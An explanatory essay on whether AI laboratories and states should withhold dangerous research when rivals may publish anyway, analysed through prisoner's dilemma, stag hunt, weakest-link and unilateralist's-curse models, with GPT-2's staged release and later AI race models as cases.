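# Unilateral restraint in publishing AI research when international rivals may publish anyway

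## What publication restraint is and why one actor cannot achieve it alone

Publication restraint in AI research means withholding or delaying a finding, code or a model, or releasing only part of it, because others could misuse it. Restraint is unilateral when one laboratory or country practises it without assurance that others will do the same. Restraint departs from normal practice in AI, where researchers post most of their papers, and often their code, online for anyone to read.

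Suppose a laboratory in California finds a training method that makes a model much better at breaking into computer networks. The method would help both criminals and the people who defend networks. Two American competitors and a group in Beijing are working on the same problem, and any of them may be weeks away from the same answer. Publishing would give attackers the method immediately. If the laboratory withholds it and another group publishes a month later, attackers get it a month later and the other group gets the credit. How useful that delay is depends on what defenders can do in a month.

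### What a laboratory can release or hold back

Developers can disclose a research result in parts. The smallest part is the fact that something works, which helps rivals because it tells them the idea is not a dead end. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) points out that the warning also informed competitors that such a model was possible. Publishing a paper reveals more because it describes the method. Developers can go further by releasing the training details (the data, the settings, and the amount of computing), then the code, and finally the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone who can download the weights can skip training altogether.

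These pieces help different people. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. A strong group close to a breakthrough wants the scientific insight and can write the code itself. Weaker groups want the code, and groups that can't afford training want the weights. So a laboratory that publishes its paper but withholds its weights hinders a fraudster but does almost nothing to slow a well-funded foreign competitor.

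Complete silence is the bluntest form of restraint, but a laboratory can also delay publication or redact details. In June 2026, Anthropic showed an attack on a cryptographic scheme called HAWK to the scheme's designers before publishing it. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) describes how biologists who found a new strain of a lethal nerve toxin in 2012 left its genetic sequence out of their first paper and gave it to colleagues working on an antitoxin. A recent AI example is *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which studies how people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite. It includes the measurements but omits the templates for generating manipulative content.

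Staged release means releasing a system in steps, usually from weaker versions to stronger ones, and watching for abuse between steps. It fails if the later stages leak early. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Sharing only with selected parties is narrower. Anthropic's Project Glasswing helped defenders patch their software while the company restricted general access to Mythos Preview. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a stricter variant for sensitive research, in which trusted institutions, after identity checks, use an AI system over a monitored connection and never hold a copy.

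### Preventing misuse and denying advantage

Laboratories withhold research to keep dangerous capabilities from third parties, such as criminals, terrorists or hostile intelligence services, and to keep valuable capabilities from competitors. These two reasons are easy to confuse. When OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in 2023 without the model's size, training data or methods, it cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" (quoted by Wasil and colleagues), leaving it unclear how much each reason influenced the decision.

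A laboratory needs other groups' cooperation when it withholds research to prevent misuse, but not when it does so to stay ahead of competitors. A laboratory that hides a technique to stay ahead keeps the benefit for itself, even if its rivals publish other work. If it hides the technique to prevent attacks, it bears the disadvantages of secrecy alone while everyone shares the benefit, which disappears as soon as another group publishes the technique. Widespread secrecy in the industry is therefore poor evidence that anyone has solved the problem of restraint, because companies would keep their best methods secret even if nobody could misuse them.

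Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a laboratory is withholding research to prevent misuse or to protect a commercial advantage. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, worried that laboratories would use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a remedy in which a committee with outside members would approve each decision to withhold and sign a public log entry recording its approval, while the dangerous content itself stays private.

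The motives for restraint are even harder to separate between states, because a government may see a rival power as both a competitor and a likely misuser. Denying the rival a result then serves both purposes. But a policy that keeps a result from Beijing may do nothing to keep it from a criminal gang, and the reverse is just as possible.

### Laboratories and states

Laboratories compete with each other, and so do governments. Laboratories compete for credit, staff, customers and investors, and publishing helps with most of these. Governments care about their military and economic position and about protecting their own citizens. A laboratory and its government can therefore disagree about whether to publish a result. A start-up may profit from releasing open weights that its government would rather keep in the country. A government may want a warning published quickly so that banks and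 hospitals can prepare, when the laboratory would rather save the finding for a product.

Governments and laboratories also have different powers. A government can compel others to keep research secret, while a laboratory can bind only itself and, through contracts, its staff. In the United States, for example, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear production secret from the moment it was created, without any official having to classify it. But a government's authority stops at its border, so a law restricting what American laboratories publish would not restrict Chinese ones. A country is not a single actor either, so a promise by the American or Chinese government to hold back a class of results is only as reliable as that government's control over its companies, its universities and the people who leave them.

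### Why one publisher is enough

Game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent choices, provides terms for describing this problem. A game is any situation in which what one participant gets depends on what the others choose. A payoff is the total value of an outcome to one player, which for a laboratory includes credit and revenue as well as the harm from an attack. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

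An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Suppose two laboratories both hold the network-attack method. If each expects the other to publish, staying quiet would protect nobody and lose it the credit, so both publish, and neither can improve matters by staying quiet on its own. Yet both might have preferred that neither publish. This is a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. Whether mutual silence could also be an equilibrium depends on how much a laboratory gains by publishing while its rival stays quiet, and different gains produce different games.

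Laboratories that withhold a method are trying to keep attackers ignorant of it. That ignorance is a shared good because it benefits everyone with a network to defend, including those who did nothing to preserve it. Most shared goods wear away gradually, as a fishing ground does when each additional boat takes a few more fish, but secrecy about a method can end all at once because a single public copy serves every attacker in the world. The loss is also permanent, and Wasil and colleagues stress that a laboratory can publish a withheld result later but cannot recall a published one.

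Restraint is less likely to hold when more groups have the same result. If ten groups each have an independent 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With three groups it is 73%. The group that publishes need not be malicious or careless. If ten groups estimate the danger honestly and their estimates vary, the group with the lowest estimate is the most likely to publish, and its error makes the result public even if the other nine keep quiet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse. The assumption of independence is questionable, however, because laboratories watch one another, and one group's silence or publication can change what the next group does.

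### GPT-2 and its replication

The first prominent test of such restraint in AI came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word of a text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam, OpenAI released a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI conceded in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems.

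A version with 355 million parameters followed in May and one with 774 million in August, while selected partners studied the bigger models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had publicly released a full-size model. The company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted a similar staged approach. For about six months, several organisations that could have ended the restraint chose not to, with no treaty or contract between them.

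It ended that same month, when two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy and put its weights online. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, valued the cloud computing at about $50,000 and reported scores similar to the original's on most datasets. They argued that withholding such models achieved little because so many others could build them, and that defenders needed the models to detect machine-written text.

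Their argument conflates the claim that others *could* publish with the claim that others *would*. The first was plainly true, but the second was much less clear, because other groups had already replicated the model without releasing it. The students' release settled the question by making the prediction come true. Their replication also relied on published work, so it was not a rediscovery, in which a second group independently finds what the first has withheld. They adapted the code of Grover, a fake-news generator from the Washington team, reused most of its settings, took the text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models, and rebuilt the training data from the recipe in OpenAI's paper. One can read this as proof that withholding was hopeless, or as proof that OpenAI and others had published nearly everything except the weights.

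OpenAI released the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. Larger language models were already available by then. In tests at Cornell University, readers had rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak evidence about the value of delay, because it is equally consistent with the delay having worked and with the delay having been unnecessary.

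### Openness, prudence and the reply "someone else will publish"

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model divided the field. Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding it was either futile or a way of creating hype. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that weighing possible misuse before release was the only sustainable course for AI research. Whittlestone and Ovadya tried to identify what the two sides disagreed about. They noted that under the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, researchers should restrict dissemination when misuse would endanger the public, but AI research should also remain open to all.

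They thought that few people value openness or prudence for its own sake, and that most disputes arise from different beliefs about facts. People disagree about the risks, including the risk that secrecy concentrates power in a few rich laboratories and nations, and about whether restriction works when another group may release the same thing. They also disagree about what is coming. Someone who expects far more dangerous systems soon has reason to build the habits and institutions of restraint early, even on a model that does not need them. That expectation is the best argument for what OpenAI did in 2019, and the argument still holds even though others replicated the model.

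Shevlane and Dafoe asked a narrower question, which was when publishing helps attackers more than defenders. They considered whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They also considered how many people would work on a fix, whether a fix exists, and how hard it would be to spread. By these criteria, disclosing software flaws favors defenders, because a patch often takes only weeks to write and then spreads over the internet. Critics of OpenAI had borrowed their case for disclosure from software security.

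AI misuse often cannot be patched. The paper cites criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Detectors are of limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade them. The paper tentatively concludes that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. This conclusion covers only security, so the wider benefits of open science could still justify publishing.

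Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard the objection that another group will soon publish the same result. They should ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This argument is strong among people who share norms, because if they all publish on the grounds that others will, they make that prediction true. But the rule identifies the best policy for a field that acts together, and doesn't ensure that the field will. A laboratory that follows the rule while a foreign competitor ignores it gives up the benefits of publishing without getting the field-wide restraint the rule assumes.

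### Futile, useful or self-defeating

Three views of unilateral restraint follow from this dispute. The first is that restraint is futile because capable rivals will rediscover a result or reconstruct it from partial information, and at least one of them will publish it. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", while both companies were withholding details of weaknesses they had found in common cryptography. This view is strongest where many groups are close to the result and weakest where one group is far ahead.

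Others answer that restraint was always meant to be temporary. It provides lead time, the period between a discovery and the moment a rival or the public has it. A few months can be enough if defenders know what to fix and can fix it that fast. If no defence exists, the delay only postpones the harm.

The harshest view is that restraint damages the side that practises it. A country whose laboratories stop publishing gives up outside scrutiny, slows its own researchers and leaves its defenders uninformed, while foreign rivals carry on. This can be true even when restraint delays attackers and rivals, so the case for it also depends on whether it sets back the country's own researchers and defenders more than it does them.

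## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or weakest link: which game describes publication

Take the two laboratories from the earlier example, which both hold a method for breaking into computer networks, and call them A and B. Each has to decide whether to publish. Three quantities determine the choice:

- b is what a laboratory gains if it alone publishes, in credit, customers, recruits and investment.
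- b′ ("b prime") is what each gains if both publish. It is smaller than b because they share the credit.
- h is the harm each of them suffers once the method is public, whoever published it.

If neither publishes, nothing changes and each gets zero. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0, 0 | −h, b − h |
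| **A publishes** | b − h, −h | b′ − h, b′ − h |

If A expects B to publish, A will lose h whatever it does, and publishing earns it b′, so A publishes too, however large h is. This is the argument that someone else will publish anyway. If A expects B to stay silent, publishing gives A b − h and silence gives it zero, so A publishes only if b is larger than h.

The numbers below illustrate how the model works and do not estimate the value or danger of any real result. The harm h is an expected value, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of losing 50 counts as a harm of 5, so a result can have a high h even if it will probably never hurt anyone.

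### How the size of the harm changes the game

If h is smaller than b′, both laboratories do better when both publish than when neither does. With b = 3, b′ = 2 and h = 1, each gets 1 when both publish. Game theorists call this game Deadlock. Ordinary AI research presumably fits this case, because a typical paper does little harm and nobody needs to coordinate.

A Deadlock between laboratories can still be bad for everyone else, because h counts only the harm to the laboratory itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI often harms people who are neither its makers nor its customers, and that companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm. A laboratory might rationally publish a fraud technique that costs pensioners a great deal, because the laboratory itself loses nothing.

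Small risks can also add up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe play earns more points in every round, even when both players choose it, but adds to a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the accumulated risk. If p is above about 13%, both would do better by playing safe. A series of papers could work the same way if each were too harmless to withhold but together they gave attackers something dangerous.

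If h lies between b′ and b, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Keep b = 3 and b′ = 2, and raise h to 2.5:

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0, 0 | −2.5, 0.5 |
| **A publishes** | 0.5, −2.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

A does better by publishing whether B withholds (0.5 rather than 0) or publishes (−0.5 rather than −2.5). The same is true of B, so both publish and each gets −0.5, although each would get 0 if both withheld. Trust doesn't help, because a laboratory would still publish even if it were certain that its rival would withhold.

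If h is larger than b, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. With h = 5 the table is:

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A publishes** | −2, −5 | −3, −3 |

Now neither laboratory wants to be the only one to publish, because it would get −2 instead of zero, so mutual silence is an equilibrium. Mutual publication is also an equilibrium, because a laboratory that expects the other to publish gets −3 by publishing and −5 by staying silent. Both prefer mutual silence, but either might publish out of fear that the other is about to.

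People often call a situation a prisoner's dilemma on evidence that fits a stag hunt just as well. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development, on the grounds that no laboratory could slow down alone. That would be true in either game. The games differ in whether a laboratory would stop if it knew for certain that the others had. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that two states racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would each prefer to stop in that case, and calls their situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

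Much of this disagreement is about how large the shared harm is. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that cooperation between two countries becomes more stable once the perceived risk exceeds the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise derives four different games from one model, largely by varying how harmful a catastrophe would be. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, either racing or restraint is possible when risk is moderate, and restraint is the only equilibrium when risk is high.

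Publication lacks that last, favorable case, at least in the simple model. Firms that are developing too fast can still reduce the danger by slowing down, but nobody can take back a paper that is already online. Raising h therefore makes mutual silence possible but never rules out mutual publication.

### Restraint as a weakest-link good

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ in what the players want, whereas "weakest link" describes how the players' choices combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for turning individual contributions into a shared good. Under the summation rule, the community gets the sum of its members' contributions, as with donations to a lifeboat. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest single contribution, and under the weakest-link rule, it gets the smallest.

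Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds a stretch of sea wall. The island floods if the sea tops the lowest stretch, so extra height elsewhere gives no protection. Secrecy about a dangerous method follows the same rule in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because in both tables one publication brings the whole harm h. The games differ in whether a player would rather publish when everyone else withholds, which is true only in the prisoner's dilemma.

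The standard theory of weakest-link public goods assumes that no player does better by being the only one not to contribute than by contributing with everyone else. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a textbook example in which contributing costs each of two players 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 if both contribute. Two contributors therefore get 1 each, a lone contributor gets −1, and a player who does nothing gets 0. These are the payoffs of the publication game with b = b′ = 1 and h = 2, with 1 added to each, so the example is a stag hunt. It would be a prisoner's dilemma if each player did better by being the only one not to contribute. A laboratory is in that position if the fame or investment it could win by being the only one to publish is worth more to it than mutual restraint.

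Hirshleifer showed that communities come closer to the best outcome under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and fall furthest short under best-shot. A resident who skimps on the wall is flooded along with everyone else, so they gain little by relying on other people's work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with human players and found, as predicted, the least free riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot.

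These results are only partly encouraging for publication restraint. The experiments were sequential, meaning that players moved in turn. In a stag hunt, that nearly solves the problem if the second player can see that the first has cooperated, because cooperating is then the best reply. A laboratory can't see its rivals' restraint. A group that is holding back a result looks the same as one that has found nothing, and the group with the result can still publish it next week. The theory also suggests that defence could suffer while the result stays secret. One good patch can protect everybody, so writing it is closer to a best-shot good, and each laboratory may leave the work to the others.

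Brooks objects that Hirshleifer's island does not even obey the weakest-link rule. A resident who distrusts the neighbours can build a wall around their own property, including the side that faces inland, and stay dry when the neighbours flood. Separate protection is wasteful, since a square island with two owners would need walls as long as five sides of the square instead of four, but the least careful neighbour no longer determines whether everyone floods.

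A laboratory or country can build the equivalent of a private wall by securing its own systems against the withheld method. This lowers its own h, the harm it suffers if the method is published. Suppose a laboratory's h falls from 5 to 2.5 while b, its benefit from publishing, stays at 3. The laboratory has moved from the stag hunt to the prisoner's dilemma, and now gains by publishing even if everyone else stays silent. So a country that defends itself well is safer if others publish, but it also has less reason to stay silent. Shared defences, which lower h for everyone, can have the same effect on incentives, though if they lower it far enough, the method no longer needs to be kept secret.

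### How much trust withholding requires

In a stag hunt, a laboratory should withhold if it is confident enough that the others will. Let Q be the probability that all of them withhold. A laboratory that stays silent gets zero with probability Q and −h otherwise. A laboratory that publishes gets b − h with probability Q and b′ − h otherwise. The harm h cancels out of the comparison whenever somebody else publishes, and withholding is better when

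Q × (h − b) > (1 − Q) × b′

The left side is the expected benefit of not being the one who ruins a shared silence. On the right is the expected cost of staying silent when someone else publishes. Rearranging gives the trust threshold:

Q > b′ / (h − b + b′)

In the stag hunt above, this threshold is 2 / (5 − 3 + 2), or 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 2 / (2.5 − 3 + 2), or about 1.33. A probability can't exceed 1, so no amount of trust makes withholding worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma.

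Q is the probability that *every* other laboratory withholds, which becomes harder to believe as their number grows. If there are n laboratories and each of the others withholds independently with probability q, then Q is q multiplied by itself n − 1 times. To keep Q above 0.5, a laboratory needs the following confidence in each of the others:

| Laboratories that hold the result | Confidence needed in each of the others |
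|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 6 | 87% |
| 11 | 93% |

If each laboratory is 90% likely to stay silent, silence is worth keeping in a group of up to seven laboratories but not eight. All eight would still prefer mutual silence, but each would think it more likely than not that one of the others will publish.

Greater danger reduces the trust that restraint requires, though less than one might expect. Raising h from 5 to 50 lowers the threshold for Q from 50% to about 4%, but with six laboratories, each must still be about 53% confident that any given other will hold back. The figures in the table assume that laboratories decide independently. If their choices always matched, 50% confidence in the whole group would be enough at h = 5, whatever the group's size.

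A laboratory may not know how many rivals have the same result, because it can see which competitors publish on a topic but not which have already found the result and kept quiet. It may therefore hold back for too long if it underestimates the number, or publish needlessly if it overestimates it.

### What rivalry does to the stag hunt

In the analysis so far, each laboratory cares only about its own payoff. Governments and some companies also care about their position relative to a rival. A model can include this by giving each side a score equal to its own payoff minus w times the other side's payoff. At w = 0 a side doesn't care what happens to its rival, and at w = 1 it considers a gain for the rival as bad as an equal loss of its own.

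Return to the stag hunt with h = 5. If A publishes alone, A gets −2 and B gets −5. A's score is therefore −2 + 5w, because B's loss now counts in A's favour. Mutual silence still scores zero. Once w passes 0.4, A prefers to publish even though it knows that B will stay silent and that publication will leave A itself worse off. At w = 0.5 the scores are:

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
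| **A withholds** | 0, 0 | −4, 0.5 |
| **A publishes** | 0.5, −4 | −1.5, −1.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the harm is the same as before and only the players' attitude to each other has changed. With milder rivalry (w = 0.2), the game is still a stag hunt, but the trust threshold rises from 50% to about 69%.

The general tipping point is w = 1 − b/h, so mutual silence about a more dangerous result can survive more rivalry. With h = 30, silence remains an equilibrium until w reaches 0.9. This assumes that publication harms both sides equally. If it would hurt B twice as much as A (10 against 5), A is tempted to publish as soon as w passes 0.2. A country that believes its own networks are better defended than its rival's will therefore find publication attractive at a lower level of hostility.

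*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race with a similar rivalry term. Each economy's security equals its own AI capability minus a coefficient times its opponent's, so an economy that pauses for safety loses ground if its opponent continues. The paper concludes that competition drives safety down to the minimum. But its security formula has no term for a disaster that hurts both sides, so neither side has a reason to hold back. With such a term, the game could become a stag hunt if the disaster were large enough.

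Whether states think this way about AI research is an open question. Askell and colleagues list an unwarranted focus on relative gains among the misconceptions that hinder cooperation between companies. That seems right for two firms in a growing market, but it is less convincing for two armies, since military security is partly a matter of relative position. Even so, if a criminal gang uses a published attack against hospitals in both countries, neither country's relative position changes. When the main danger of a result comes from third parties, only a very hostile government would count the shared damage as a gain.

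### The most optimistic actor decides

Restraint can fail even if nobody is selfish or hostile, because of the unilateralist's curse: the least worried group can decide for everyone by publishing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of a team that accidentally creates an airborne variant of HIV. Most members think publishing is too risky, but one thinks it would help people develop defences. That member mentions the variant at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

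In their model, publication has a true value V that nobody knows. Each member of the group forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors (the probability that an error falls below a given size), the chance that at least one of N members publishes is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1, so that publishing is a mistake, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single member publishes wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member does so is about 50% in a group of four and about 82% in a group of ten. The individual estimates are unbiased, and their average gets more accurate as the group grows, but publication depends on the highest estimate, which tends to get further from the truth.

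The curse also makes cooperation harder in the stag hunt. Suppose that six laboratories hold a result with a true h of 5, and that each estimates h with a standard error of 2. A laboratory that estimates h at less than 3 thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, or something milder, and publishes. Each has a 16% chance of making that error, so the chance that at least one does is about 65%. A laboratory whose own estimate is exactly right can predict that the others may make this error. The probability that all five of them withhold is only 42%, below the 50% it needs, so it publishes too.

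Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, which they call the principle of conformity. They suggest several ways of doing so:

- *Pooling evidence.* The group shares its data and reasoning before anyone acts. This is often impractical for dangerous research, since sharing the information may be the very thing in dispute.
- *Discounting one's own estimate.* A member asks what publication is worth on the assumption that everyone else has judged it more harshly. In one version of the model, in which proposals are as likely to be good as bad, a member of a pair should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it exceeds 1.
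- *Deferring to a procedure.* The group holds a vote, or lets an institution decide. After two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons programmes, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such risks and to seek outside advice.

National institutions shift the problem from laboratories to governments without solving it. If every laboratory obeys its own government, the government that views publication most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a project that any one of them could carry out. Four will respect the result, but the fifth intends to go ahead regardless. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the fifth should have a vote, but excluding it would not stop it from carrying out the project.

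The best objection to the principle comes from *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the paper, which argues that the historical record favours people who acted without permission. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone usefully corrected for it. They add that modern science may no longer need that correction because it rewards originality and being first.

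Their reply is plausible but doesn't establish that AI researchers publish too much. It supports a narrower rule, that a laboratory should treat the others' silence as evidence of danger when it is the only one in favour of publishing. The rule applies only if the laboratory has reason to think that the others have the result and are withholding it because they consider it dangerous.

The remedies also depend on goodwill. Better evidence can change the mind of a laboratory that underestimates the harm, but it won't stop one that estimates the harm correctly and still profits from publishing. Nor will it stop a state that values its rival's losses highly enough. Outsiders will find it hard to tell a mistaken publisher from a self-interested one, because the self-interested publisher will usually say that it acted for the common good.

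### Enforcement, assurance and the five factors

In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint requires a change in the payoffs, most obviously a penalty for publishing. In the example with h = 2.5, a laboratory gains only 0.5 by publishing while the others withhold. A slightly larger penalty, if it is certain to be imposed, turns the game into a stag hunt, but a fragile one. At a penalty of 0.6, a laboratory does better by withholding only if it is more than 93% sure that the others will too. At a penalty of 1 it must be more than 67% sure, and above 2 it does better by withholding whatever the others do.

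A stag hunt needs no penalty in principle, since nobody wants to be the first to publish. The players lack assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the others will hold back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this argument about a treaty against building superintelligence, where the hard part would be verifying that both sides complied, and punishment would not strictly be necessary. A laboratory that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt will rely on friendly assurances and find that its rivals publish anyway. If governments make the opposite mistake, they may think cooperation is impossible without an international enforcer and give up on an agreement that would have held.

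Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI in the year it withheld GPT-2, identify five factors that make cooperation more likely in either case: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. Their paper is about whether companies invest enough in safety, but its payoff table has the same form as the one for publication. The table below applies the five factors to the stag hunt with h = 5, improving one payoff at a time by one unit. The examples are hypothetical.

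| Factor | Meaning for publication | Example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the others to withhold | Regular contact between research heads | 50% (unchanged) |
| Shared upside | Mutual silence is worth more | Grants for groups that hold back | 40% |
| Low exposure | A lone withholder loses less | Dated proof of discovery that preserves credit | 33% |
| Low advantage | A lone publisher gains less | Conferences that refuse dangerous papers | 40% |
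| Shared downside | Joint publication is worth less | No credit for groups that follow a first publisher | 33% |

Whether it is more useful to protect lone withholders or to reward mutual silence depends on how much trust already exists. If a laboratory thinks there is only a 20% chance that the others will withhold, a unit of protection is worth four times as much to it as a unit of reward, because it expects to need the protection four times as often as it would receive the reward. Trust is low between laboratories in rival countries, so preserving credit for withheld discoveries might do more there than celebrating shared restraint.

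The factors also affect one another. A laboratory that sees its rivals' incentives to cooperate grow has more reason to trust them, which gives them more reason to trust it. Distrust spreads in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend that companies explain their release decisions and allow some outside scrutiny, and they warn that hostile rhetoric about AI competition can be self-fulfilling. They expect cooperation to be harder when the leaders are nearly level, because each gains more from a small advantage.

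Some argue that the stag hunt is the easier problem because any solution to a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Repeated dealings with the same rivals, which a single payoff table leaves out, can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt.

### When one publication does not do all the harm

The model's most important assumption is that the first publication does all the damage, which would make it pointless to stay silent after someone else has published. This assumption is often false. If a rival has published only a paper, a laboratory that releases working code for the same method can still make matters much worse.

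Suppose that one publication does half the harm and a second does the other half. A laboratory should then withhold regardless of what its rivals do if half of h is larger than both b, the credit for publishing alone, and b′, the credit for joining an earlier publisher. This is the case with b = 3, b′ = 2 and h = 8. Publishing alone yields 3 − 4 = −1, against zero for silence, and joining an earlier publisher adds 2 in credit but another 4 in harm. Unilateral restraint is not futile here, because it serves the laboratory's own interests without any trust or enforcement.

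With a smaller harm, the same change produces an anti-coordination game, in which each laboratory wants to publish only if the other does not. At h = 5, a lone publisher gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so each laboratory prefers to publish if the other is silent. If the other has published, joining in adds 2 in credit but 2.5 in harm, so each prefers to hold back. Trust then works against restraint, as Askell and colleagues note of such games in general, because a laboratory that is confident of its rival's silence has more reason to publish.

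Much therefore depends on what a rival has released. If it has put complete weights online, a second copy adds little, and the original tables apply. Most of the harm may still be avoidable if the rival has only described an idea in general terms. A laboratory that says "it's already out there" should be able to specify which parts are out there and who can use them.

Secrecy can also be weaker than its weakest link, because each group can publish only what its own idea of restraint allows and the fragments can still add up to the whole secret. The students assembled their copy of GPT-2 from published parts in this way. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in the late 1970s the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments then knew and all of them had kept secret.

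Askell and colleagues point out other complications that games of this kind leave out. Cooperation comes in degrees, a company can defect without meaning to, and an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken it. All three are likely in publication. A researcher may include a detail in an appendix without realising that it was the missing step, and a rival may read this as deliberate betrayal and publish in return. In a stag hunt, cooperation can fail this way even though every laboratory wanted to withhold its research.

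The tables also give every laboratory the same payoffs, but in practice laboratories may be playing different games. Six laboratories might have the same result, for example, where five have large businesses to protect and an h of 5, and the sixth is a start-up with few customers and an h of 2.5. The start-up gains by publishing, whatever the others do. The other five know this, so they have no reason to wait. Assurances among the five achieve nothing until someone changes the start-up's incentives. A penalty or payment worth more than 0.5 would remove its reason to publish while the others stay silent, but only a government or funder with some hold over the start-up could provide one.

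## What formal models of AI races say about openness

Researchers have built more elaborate models of AI races than the publication game above, but in most of them the players choose how fast to work or how careful to be, not whether to publish. The exception is a 2026 model of open-sourcing. The other models are still relevant to publication because publishing changes conditions that are fixed in them, such as what competitors know about each other, how far apart they are, how many there are and what the loser gets.

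### Knowing how close a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

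Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and all teams choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the higher chance of winning brings an expected gain of es × ε/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and the added risk in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

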